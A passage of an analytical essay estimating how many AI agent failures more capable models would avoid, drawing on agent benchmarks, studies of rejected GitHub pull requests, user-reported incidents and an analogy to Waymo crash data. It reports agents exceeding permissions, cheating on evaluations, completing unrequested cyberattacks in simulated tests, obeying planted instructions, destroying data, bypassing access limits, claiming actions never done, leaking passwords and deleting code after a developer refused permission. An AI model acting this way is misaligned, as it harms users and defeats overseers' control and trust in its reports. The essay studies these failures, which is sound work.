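| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 90.7% | 85% | 9.4% | 69.1% | 66% |

Supplying the missing facts removes between two-thirds and 85% of the failures, and the share is no smaller for models that are better at asking. The effect is this large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking and that at least one model usually solved when told everything. Supplying the facts would remove a far smaller share of failures for an operator whose requests are mostly clear.

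The scoring also magnifies small gaps in judgement, because an agent fails the task if it leaves even one question unanswered. On the database tasks, Claude uncovered 61% of the missing facts. An agent with an independent 61% chance of uncovering each of four facts would uncover all four in only 14% of attempts. With a 90% chance per fact, it would uncover all four in 66% of attempts.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models have enough raw capability but are limited by their judgement. Results from GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 partly support this. The two models solve equally many tasks when given all the information, but when they have to ask for it, GPT-5.4 solves three times as many database tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex. It does no better on the coding tasks. A better model could also know when to ask, so these are capability failures too.

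Noticing a gap also depends on looking in the right places. Claude uncovered 61% of the missing facts when it had access to the database, the written request and the colleague, but only 11% without the database. An agent that explores more thoroughly or better understands what it finds would presumably notice more gaps.

Claw-Eval includes 38 consultations in which a simulated client reveals information only when asked. Ye and colleagues found that the quality of a model's questions correlated strongly with its success across 13 models (0.87), while the number of rounds hardly correlated with it (0.07). But part of the first correlation comes from the scoring method, because the ratings of question quality count towards the score. In one published example, they make up 35% of the mark for completing the task.

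### Acting outside permission

Failing to ask can lead to a scope violation, as it did with Claw-Eval's three contacts called Zhang. These violations are easy to miss, so it is hard to compare how often models commit them. Ye and colleagues checked 14 models' runs with fixed rules that matched each forbidden action against the tool records, and found 96 violations. A language model given the full transcripts and the scoring code missed 37 of them (39%). In a test on five of the models, giving it the complete server logs as well didn't help. The cases it missed in that test included irreversible actions taken before the user confirmed and transactions nobody had authorised. Most labelling studies rely on a language model to count failures, so they probably undercount scope violations.

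How a study scores violations can also change its estimate of progress. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

The avoidable share can vary just as widely depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose an old model fails 50 of 100 tasks and never cheats. A new model solves 60 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 15. If cheating counts as failure, the new model fails 40% of the tasks and the upgrade avoids 20% of the failures. If cheating counts as success, the new model fails 15% and the upgrade avoids 70%. Leaving out the cheated tasks gives a failure rate of 15 in 75, or 20%, and an avoidable share of 60%. An operator who needs the work done within the rules should count cheating as failure and use the avoidable share of 20%.

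Stronger models may also commit more violations. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on fully simulated tests run with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That increase could come from a greater tendency to go beyond the task, a greater ability to finish what the model starts, or both. If each model attempted such an attack in 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%, the results would roughly match those reported. Completed attacks would have risen more than fourfold even though both models attempted them equally often. Greater ability reduces most failures, but it can increase the number of completed violations.

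### Better understanding or separate training

One view is that as models understand instructions better, they will less often fail to ask for missing information or go beyond what they are allowed to do. An agent that understands why a refund limit exists is less likely to exceed it by accident. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, the models that solved more tasks when given all the information also did better when they had to ask for it, though this comparison covers only four models. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke fewer rules, and Naik and colleagues say that more capable models are generally safer.

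That last claim is weaker than it sounds. Their overall score requires the right tool calls and a correct answer, so it mostly measures whether the agent did the job. About a third of the scenarios contain added difficulties, including malicious instructions planted in the text a tool returns, but the main scores combine these scenarios with ordinary ones, so a higher score doesn't show that a model resists planted instructions better. Claw-Eval has similar cases, such as a scanned paper containing an instruction for the reviewing agent to recommend acceptance. Separate results for such cases, across weak and strong models, would be more informative, because an agent can understand a planted instruction perfectly and still wrongly obey it.

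The opposing view is that these failures need targeted training and oversight. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, by rewarding it for asking relevant questions that uncovered the missing facts. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and code. This shows that training a model to ask questions works, though general progress might have brought the same improvement later. The Astra result also fits the opposing view, since a model that was stronger overall completed more violations.

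Comparing successive models can't show whether better capabilities would reduce rule violations, because developers usually improve a model's general ability and its training on rules at the same time. If GPT-5.4 asks more often than GPT-5.3-Codex, either change could be the reason. A better test would vary only one model's reasoning effort and count rule violations separately from other failures. If both fell, better understanding would be a plausible remedy for the violations.

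Developers can prevent some violations without knowing whether stronger models would still commit them. If the refund tool itself rejects any payment above $100, the agent can't pay out $400, whether or not it understands the limit. A harness can't make an agent ask for clarification in the same way, because it would have to identify which requests are unclear.

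## What records of deployed agents show

Public records exist for some of the tasks that agents do for real users, but they rarely give the cause of a failure, and nobody reruns the task with a better model. They can therefore be used to set an upper bound on how many failures the agent might be responsible for, but not to measure the share that a more capable model would avoid.

### Code changes that projects rejected

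The largest public record comes from GitHub, a website where developers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a project by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers discuss, test, and then merge into the code or close. Coding agents such as OpenAI Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot now submit pull requests too. Three teams have used AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests from 2025, to study why maintainers reject them.

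Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from popular projects. They attributed 126 of the rejections (35.7%) to the agent, because automated tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) had other causes, such as duplicated work or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no usable evidence of the cause, often because someone had closed the pull request without comment. Two annotators coded each case independently and agreed closely (kappa about 0.90).

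The agent caused between 126 (35.7%) and 243 (68.8%) of the 353 rejections, depending on how many of the unknown cases were its fault. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 126 of 236, or 53%, but that assumes maintainers who say nothing have the same reasons as those who explain. They may have different reasons, since a maintainer might not bother to explain what is wrong with an obviously broken change, and a developer might quietly close his own experiment.

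Peralta and colleagues conclude that agents' failures were not the main cause of rejection. Their data don't settle this, because the upper bound on the share of rejections caused by those failures is well above half.

Better models would probably remove only some of the failures attributed to the agent. A harness that ran the project's tests before submitting would catch some of the 126 failures without a better model. Others may come from a request that left out what the maintainers wanted. But some of the 110 rejections with "other causes" could be capability failures, because a more able agent might have searched for existing work before duplicating it. The bounds therefore apply to the share of failures that were the agent's fault as the annotators defined it, and the share a better model would avoid could fall outside them.

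### Why the three studies differ

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 600 rejected pull requests. The largest group, 228 (38%), had been abandoned, meaning they closed without meaningful human involvement. Another 142 (24%) were duplicates. Faults in the code accounted for 133 (22%), and 99 of those had failed the project's automated build or tests. In 13 cases (2%), the agent ignored reviewers' instructions or ran into licensing problems, such as an unsigned contributor agreement. Another 38 had disappeared before anyone could read them.

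Abandonment describes how a pull request ended and doesn't explain why. If the abandoned and missing cases count as unknown, the agent was at fault in 146 to 412 of the 600, or 24% to 69%. This covers nearly all of Peralta and colleagues' range, so the 22% and the 35.7% don't really conflict.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents with 109 from human authors. Nobody gave a reason for 69.0% of the agents' rejections or 62.4% of the people's. Reviewers cited bugs or broken compatibility in only about 1% of each group's rejections. Adding other complaints about the work itself, such as poor design, excessive size or the wrong branch, brings the total to about 7% for agents and 9% for people.

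| Study | Rejections | Author's fault, at least | Author's fault, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 69% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 24% | 69% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 | 7% | 78% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, people | 109 | 9% | 72% |

The lower bounds differ mainly because Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion, while the other two teams also counted failed tests. If a change failed its tests and a maintainer closed it without comment, Peralta and colleagues would blame the agent, but Nakashima and colleagues would record the reason as unknown.

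The samples also differ. Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed, which probably removed many of those that Ehsani and colleagues call abandoned. They also sampled agents roughly in proportion to how many rejected pull requests each had, so Claude Code supplied 8 of their 353 cases, compared with 109 of 545 in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. The mix of agents matters because they behave differently. Inactivity explains 32% of Devin's rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample but only 1% of Codex's, since Devin can automatically close its own pull requests when nobody responds.

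The comparison with people's pull requests suggests that many apparent agent failures are normal in software projects. Maintainers also close people's pull requests without comment, and they complain about quality about as often when rejecting people's work as when rejecting agents'. With only 109 human cases, though, the study could miss a moderate difference. It also compares only rejected work, and rejection rates vary widely among agents. Projects accepted 82.6% of people's pull requests, 85.8% of Codex's, and about 55% of Devin's and Copilot's.

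### Why "not merged" doesn't mean "failed"

A pull request can remain unmerged because nobody has decided on it yet. Ehsani and colleagues report that projects merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests, while Nakashima and colleagues report 55%. Both papers' published totals imply 2,139 merges, and the percentages differ because Nakashima and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open. For all five agents together, leaving these out lowers the unmerged share from 28.5% to 23.2%. If that share were treated as a failure rate, the rate would fall by nearly a fifth because of the change in counting alone.

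Some closed pull requests never had a chance of being merged. One was labeled in its title as a test that nobody should merge. Another was a user's experiment to see how Copilot would handle a task. A pull request closed as a duplicate may also contain good work, as when a maintainer closes it because another one combines several related changes.

Merged changes can also contain failures. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had helped with 56 of them (15.4%). In half of those cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added code directly. Reviewers commonly helped with missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions.

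If the same rates hold across the 9,799 pull requests that both samples came from, about 1,290 rejections were clearly the agent's fault and about 950 merges needed a reviewer's help. Not all of that help corrected a mistake, but counting only rejections could miss a large part of the agents' errors. Even code merged without comment may have a fault that appears months later.

### Safety failures that users reported

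GitHub users can also file an issue, a public report of a problem with software. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 in which an agent caused unintended harm during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical. One report can fall into several categories, and the table gives the five most common categories.

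| What the agent did | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40% |
| Destroyed data, code or files | 134 | 24% |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | 18% |
| Lost track of the project's state or earlier constraints | 89 | 16% |
| Claimed an action without evidence of having done it | 86 | 16% |

A more capable model would plausibly have avoided some of these incidents. One agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data without checking how much capacity the project needed. Another crashed a live service by adding a software library that couldn't run on the user's platform. A third relied on eight-day-old notes and planned to rebuild a login system that already worked.

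Reports of agents losing track of earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, even though the total number of labels in December was still close to its August peak. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to take in more text may be the reason, but they can't confirm it because many reports don't name the model. Even so, the decline is one of the few signs in deployment records that a failure became less common as models improved.

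Other incidents had nothing to do with the model's ability. In one, the agent's file-writing tool corrupted special characters. A better model would have used the same tool, though it might have noticed the damage.

Failures involving permissions are harder to judge. An agent debugging a login error searched the user's machine for passwords and sent them to an outside service. A more capable model might be more careful with passwords, or it might be better at finding them. A harness that denied access to the password file would prevent the leak either way. Another agent asked a developer for permission to change a list of offensive words used to block abusive usernames. The developer chose "no", and the agent deleted the code anyway. A model that understood the list's purpose might not have tried, but the harness should have enforced the refusal.

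Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 incidents to the model and six to the software around it. With so few cases, the model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths.

Their selection also favoured failures caused by the model. They dropped six agent frameworks because most of the issues there concerned interfaces, local setup and other software problems, and they removed setup errors from the remaining reports. The 547 incidents therefore can't show how often the model causes failures in deployed coding tools.

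### Silent failures in one long-running agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect information, write summaries and send them to him. In every incident, something was failing while the automated checks reported that everything was working. This lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

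In one case, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail. A logging mistake then saved the error messages where the next step's research notes belonged. The language model read the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the assistant delivered it as a routine report.

The system could have prevented this false report by cleaning up the character or keeping error messages out of the notes. A more careful model might also have prevented it by recognising that its input was a list of errors. Wu says redirecting the error messages was enough to stop the chain of events. As with smoking and alcohol in the cancer example, prevention could be credited in full to either a better model or better software.

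Judging by Wu's descriptions, the model's behaviour contributed to at least five of the 22 incidents. It invented the platform crisis, a set of repair instructions and a software release. It sometimes left out a line that a program required, which scrambled the rest of the message. It also wrote notes in a file reserved for control signals, which silenced the assistant for 13 hours. A better model might have avoided any of these, although better software would have stopped them too.

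A better model in the assistant could not have prevented most of the other failures. One job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied it access to a disk. The same restriction also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty output looked normal.

But Claude, working as a coding assistant, helped build this system and write the incident reports, and a more capable assistant might have made fewer of these mistakes. A company might get that benefit if it also upgrades its coding assistant, but not if it upgrades only the model that answers its customers.

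Wu and Claude classified the 22 incidents themselves, with no independent check, and all of them come from one system. They included only silent failures, so crashes that raised an alarm are missing.

### Restarts that erase an agent's memory

Companies often run agents in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Platforms such as Docker treat containers as disposable and routinely stop and replace them. A restart clears the program's working memory, and a replacement also deletes any files kept inside the container. This is fine for a program that stores everything elsewhere, but an agent that doesn't could lose an unfinished conversation or a payment request awaiting approval.

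*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined the code of 433 public agent systems built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. Of the 265 that needed to keep information between requests, 99 (37%) would lose it in a restart and 110 (42%) would lose it when the container was replaced. Of the 56 systems that pause for human input and could be assessed, 23 (41%) would lose the paused run. In 6% of all the systems, every user shared a single conversation.

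To check these predictions, they ran 12 of the systems with the same model and restarted, stopped or replaced the containers. Fourteen of 16 predicted failures occurred. The other two were prevented by a safeguard that was in the packaged software but not visible in the public code. The system coped in seven of the eight cases where it was expected to, and the remaining case was inconclusive.

The conversation test checked whether earlier messages still reached the model, so no model could have passed when the software had lost them. Better reasoning also doesn't give an agent more time to finish work after a stop signal. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds, but Docker kills the program after 10 seconds by default. All eight deployments the researchers could assess kept the 10-second limit.

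A more capable model could help with some of the consequences. When the researchers interrupted one system and sent its request again, it repeated an action it had already taken. A careful model could check the payment records before repeating a refund, if it had a tool to do so. Developers more often solve the problem in code, for example by giving each payment a unique number so that a second attempt has no effect.

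The 37% is the share of systems that are at risk from restarts, which could be very different from the share of failures that restarts cause. An agent that restarts once a month may lose only a few conversations that way and spoil far more by misunderstanding customers. The sample also consists of public code, which may include demonstrations with hardly any users.

### What never reaches a record

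A failure enters a public issue tracker only if someone notices it, connects it to the agent, and reports it. Trackers therefore overrepresent visible and severe failures. People are more likely to notice a deleted project than a slightly wrong summary. The developer with the oversized database discovered the problem only after six months, when he had a $2,400 bill. Had the waste been $5 a month, he might never have noticed. Companies also tend to handle incidents internally, so public reports contain little about them.

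Automated monitoring misses failures too. Wu's system had 4,286 software tests, but a person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the incidents. This comparison understates how well the tests work, because failures they caught before release never became incidents. The data also omit failures that were still undetected when the study ended, so the longest delay before discovery could exceed 60 days.

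Most of these records also lack a count of the work that went well. The 547 safety failures are 3.3% of the issues collected, but nobody knows how many coding sessions produced them. More than 65% of the incidents involved fixing bugs or setting up software. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that such tasks are riskier because the agent can change the system. That is plausible, but people may just use coding agents for these tasks most often. Robotaxi records are more useful in this respect because they can include miles driven as well as crashes.

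Growth in use can raise the number of reports even if agents become safer. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If sessions doubled and the failure rate fell by a third, the number of failures would still rise by a third.

Surveys can reach organisations that don't publish their incidents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. According to Ritchie and colleagues' summary, 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and reliability is the biggest development problem. The survey doesn't estimate what share of failures better capabilities would remove, but it suggests that these organisations' own records also depend on what people happen to notice.

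The same survey found that 68% of production agents take at most 10 steps before a person has to step in. Practitioners limit what their agents can do in order to keep them reliable. The agents' failure rates therefore depend on both the model's ability and how much work the company trusts it with.

### Why failure rates may not fall as models improve

If a company allows longer runs because it has a better model, the share of runs that fail may stay the same. In the earlier example, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% while lengthening runs from 10 steps to 100 leaves the failure rate at just under 10%.

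A change in the type of task can have the same effect. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but 55% of their performance improvements. If developers moved agents from documentation to performance work, the overall merge rate could fall even if the agents improved at both.

People may also check a better agent's work less. Suppose the refund agent handles 900 simple requests and 100 disputes, and gets 5% of the simple requests and 40% of the disputes wrong. A better model reduces these rates to 2% and 20%. The company then gives it 600 simple requests and 400 disputes, and its staff check fewer decisions, so they catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. The table, which uses invented figures, shows each change separately.

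| | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Caught by staff | Reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85 | 68 | 17 |
| New model, same requests and checks | 38 | 30 | 8 |
| New model, same requests, fewer checks | 38 | 15 | 23 |
| New model, more disputes, fewer checks | 92 | 37 | 55 |

The new model avoids 55% of the failures on the original requests. But if the company records only the errors its staff catch, recorded errors fall from 68 to 37 while the number reaching customers more than triples. The upgrade may still be worthwhile, because the agent now handles 300 disputes that employees would otherwise have settled, and they might also have made errors.

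Data on how people use coding agents partly support this account. Anthropic found that in the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that greater capability wasn't the only reason, and that existing models could already work more independently than people let them.

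The Decoder's report on the same research says possible reasons include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users don't interrupt the agent much more often than new users do, so they don't seem to make up for the missing approvals by stepping in.

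Longer working time is only a rough sign of harder tasks, since an agent may also take longer when it checks its work or gets stuck. The longest sessions may also differ from ordinary ones. These figures show that people are handing over more control, but not how often the agents failed or how much harder the tasks became, so they can't establish that harder tasks have cancelled out the gains from better models.

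An operator could test this by running the old and new models on a random sample of requests saved from before an upgrade, in a copy of the system that issues no real refunds. Repeating the comparison on requests from after the upgrade would show how much the tasks had changed. To include silent failures, staff would also have to check a random sample of decisions that drew no complaints.

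## A test of the method on road crashes

In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, used cause labels to estimate that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of crashes if they otherwise drove like people. Waymo's driverless robotaxis have since covered more than 270 million miles. In 2026, IIHS found that they crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

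### How IIHS reached a third

Driver error is the final failure in the chain of events behind 94% of US crashes, and many people took this to mean that automation would prevent nearly all of them. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, objected that automated cars would still crash if they made the same mistakes as people. They sorted the driver-related factors in each crash in a federal survey into five categories. The survey covered 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007, according to *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022). In each crash, somebody had called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing.

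| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% with this category alone |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% of crashes, outside the first two rows |
| Execution | Swerving too little or too much | 23%, outside the first two rows |
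| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17%, outside the first two rows |

The researchers assumed that automated cars would perceive hazards better than people and could not be drunk or asleep. Such cars would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, or 33%, and leave 67%. In its first release, IIHS put the perception-only share at 24%, so news reports from the time often give a total of 34%.

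### What "only" leaves out

The estimate counts a crash as avoidable through better perception only if the driver made no other kind of error. The last three rows add up to 81%, although only 67% of crashes remain, so many of the remaining crashes had more than one cause. Some of them may also have involved a perception error, but the estimate counts none of those as preventable by better perception.

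This would be correct if every error were enough to cause a crash by itself, like the three faults in the refund example. But road crashes often happen only because errors combine. Templeton's *IIHS is wrong in claim that only 1/3rd of crashes can be prevented* describes a driver who follows too closely and looks down at the radio just as the car in front brakes. Either watching the road or keeping a longer distance might have prevented the crash. As with smoking and alcohol, each repair deserves full credit, but the IIHS rule counts this crash as one that would still happen.

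Late perception can also cause an execution error, as when a driver notices a hazard too late and swerves too hard. The crash then has both factors, and the rule treats it as unavoidable even though better perception could have prevented both errors.

Suppose 20% of all crashes combined a perception error with some other driver error. Perfect perception and sobriety could then prevent between 33% and 53% of crashes, depending on how many of those combined crashes would not have happened without the perception error, and the labels would be the same whatever that number was.

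The study counts every crash with an incapacitated driver as preventable, whatever else the driver did. A crash therefore counts as preventable if the driver was drunk and speeding, but not if the driver was distracted and speeding. That may be reasonable, since drinking often makes people drive fast, but it relies on the assumption that the drinking caused the speeding.

Other assumptions push the estimate up. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers assumed every car on the road was automated, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. They also did not account for new kinds of crash that automation might introduce.

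### The industry's 72%

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions, replied on the day of the release. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argues that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It attributes 38% of crashes to those behaviours and adds them to the original 34%, which makes 72%.

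The 38% matches the sum of the published figures for speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%). But Mueller's slides point out that one crash can involve both, so adding the figures may count some crashes twice. If every illegal manoeuvre had also involved speeding, the total from the journal article's figures would be 33% + 23% = 56%. If the two never occurred together, it would be 33% + 23% + 15% = 71%. PAVE also describes these percentages as shares of road deaths, although most of the crashes in the survey killed nobody.

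PAVE's total also assumes that a speeding crash would not have happened at a legal speed, even if the driver made other errors. For perception, by contrast, IIHS counted only the crashes that had no other driver error. PAVE's total is therefore close to a maximum for its list of improvements, while the perception part of the IIHS estimate is close to a minimum.

Obeying the law would not prevent every crash labelled as a planning error. In one crash that Mueller describes, a Toyota Camry with no tread left on its rear tyres was travelling near the speed limit when it hit standing water on a downhill bend, spun, and struck a utility pole. The investigators gave the tyres as the immediate reason, so this crash falls outside the 94% attributed to driver error. They also noted that the car was going too fast for the conditions. A car that slowed down for the rain, instead of only keeping to the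 limit, might not have crashed.

Most of the dispute was about what developers would build. IIHS worried that passengers would want their cars to put speed ahead of safety. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* reports PAVE's reply that no developer had even hinted at offering such a choice. Templeton thought predicting other people would be the hardest skill to get right. He expected planning and execution to be the easiest, because developers can practise dangerous situations in a simulator.

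Carrier Management quoted Cicchino as saying that the aim was to show what would happen if developers did not deal with the other errors. IIHS had not presented its figure as a forecast. The warning is sensible, but people can easily quote "a third of crashes" without the condition.

The estimate depended much more on the assumption that automated cars would not speed or break rules than on the exact labels. That assumption moved the estimate by as much as 38 points with the same crashes and labels, while changing the perception figure from 24% to 23% moved it by one point. A survey of human drivers can't show which of their habits an automated car will share. Similarly, when an operator is about to replace an agent's model, a tally of the old agent's errors can't show which of them the new one will repeat.

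### Waymo's crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each company report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported.

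Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, which allows for chance in the small number of Waymo crashes, is 60% to 75%.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25–40% |
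| Single vehicle | 4 | 15% | 6–40% |
| Drove into the back of another car | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
| Another car drove into its back | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 39% | 26–59% |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 23% | 12–45% |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

If the 2020 labels applied to these roads, removing every perception-only and incapacitation crash would have cut the total by 33%. For a 68% cut, about half of the other crashes would have to disappear too (35 of the remaining 67 percentage points). Either the robotaxis also plan, predict or execute better than people, or better perception prevents many crashes that had several causes. Probably both are true, but crash rates alone can't separate the two effects.

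The mix of crash types suggests that robotaxis may be good at prediction, the skill Templeton expected to be hardest. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared this mix between driverless and human crashes. The comparison requires no mileage, so it can include operators other than Waymo, although Waymo still supplied 79% of the driverless crashes. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Drivers making such a turn must judge a gap in traffic, which IIHS classed as prediction.

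The evidence for this is indirect. People also cause these collisions by failing to look, and a taxi company can choose routes with fewer difficult turns. A language model assigned Jang's crash types with 74% overall accuracy. Its accuracy on this type cannot be checked against the federal data.

Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons of its cars with human drivers, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* applies the same method to 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

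Rear-end crashes therefore fell by about half, but their share of all injury crashes rose from about 17% to 48%. In most of them, the other driver hits the robotaxi. Jang found that, in crashes above a set level of severity, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. A better robotaxi can prevent only some of the crashes in which it is hit from behind, but automating the other cars might prevent many more. The reduction in crashes in today's mixed traffic may therefore understate the reduction on the fully automated roads that IIHS imagined in 2020.

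### Why 68% doesn't settle the argument

The measured 68% is close to PAVE's 72% and about twice the IIHS estimate, but the figures cover different kinds of crashes. The 2020 labels came from crashes serious enough to need an ambulance and a tow truck, on all kinds of roads nationwide. The 2026 comparison includes milder crashes in four cities and leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person at the wheel. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

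The result also varies by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Someone who looked only at San Francisco might conclude that IIHS was right in 2020.

San Francisco shows how much the human baseline matters. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline for the same city is 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo adds an allowance for crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Its choice of streets is probably fairer, since traffic in the city centre is more dangerous than in the suburbs. With these baselines, IIHS estimates a 76% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes and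 Waymo estimates 90%, though Waymo's figure also covers a later period.

The result also depends on which crashes the researchers count. The IIHS researchers were confident that a person would have reported 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes, and labelled the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 would raise the reduction from 68% to about 88%.

Injury figures also favour robotaxis because many of the cars are empty. Having fewer people in danger is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about two-fifths of the gap between the driverless and human figures.

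The human baseline also includes older cars that lack modern safety features, but this seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance-claims study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones.

These problems cast doubt on the exact size of the reduction, but not on whether it is large. Even so, the comparison can't give the avoidable share for perception, because the 68% is the effect of replacing the whole driver. A robotaxi service changes the sensors, the decisions, the choice of roads and the maintenance all at once, and Waymo also has remote staff who can assist its cars.

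### When the robotaxi contributes to the crash

Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of 64 driverless crashes involving Waymo and 9 of 41 involving Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless service in 2023. Waymo's 10 crashes amount to 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are the main contributor in half of their crashes, their rate is about 2.0 per million miles, and Waymo's is 90% lower. This comparison is rough because nobody judged the human crashes in the same way.

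These judgements concern responsibility and don't show whether the car misperceived something or made a bad decision. Of all 159 reportable crashes, including those with a safety driver on board, 53 were rear-end crashes. The automated car ran into another vehicle in 3 of these but may have been the main contributor in 7. In at least four cases, it may have caused the crash without hitting the vehicle ahead, for example by stopping suddenly. A car that brakes for no good reason may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there or misjudged a harmless one.

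The best-known failures are just as hard to assign to one category. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the car first had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of it, and then failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. The "only" rule would give better perception no credit for preventing this crash, even though identifying her sooner might have left more time to predict her path and avoid her. Templeton had argued that computers would tend to make one very bad mistake, whereas people make several small ones that add up. The Tempe crash doesn't fit that pattern, though it is a single case from an early test programme.

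In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit and then dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An annotator could attribute the dragging to a failure to detect where she was or to a wrong decision to keep moving. In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Investigators can examine the sequence of errors in such crashes in detail, but three widely reported cases are weak evidence of what usually goes wrong.

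The federal crash reports are a weak basis for labelling the rest. The companies write the descriptions and black out parts of nearly all of them. Jang also found that the wording can mislead a language model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, reading the company's description, agreed in only 7. To separate perception errors from decision errors, an investigator would need the car's own log of what it detected. The investigator could then replay the scene with correct detections and see whether the car still crashed, much as researchers did with the navigation agent that searched for a vase.
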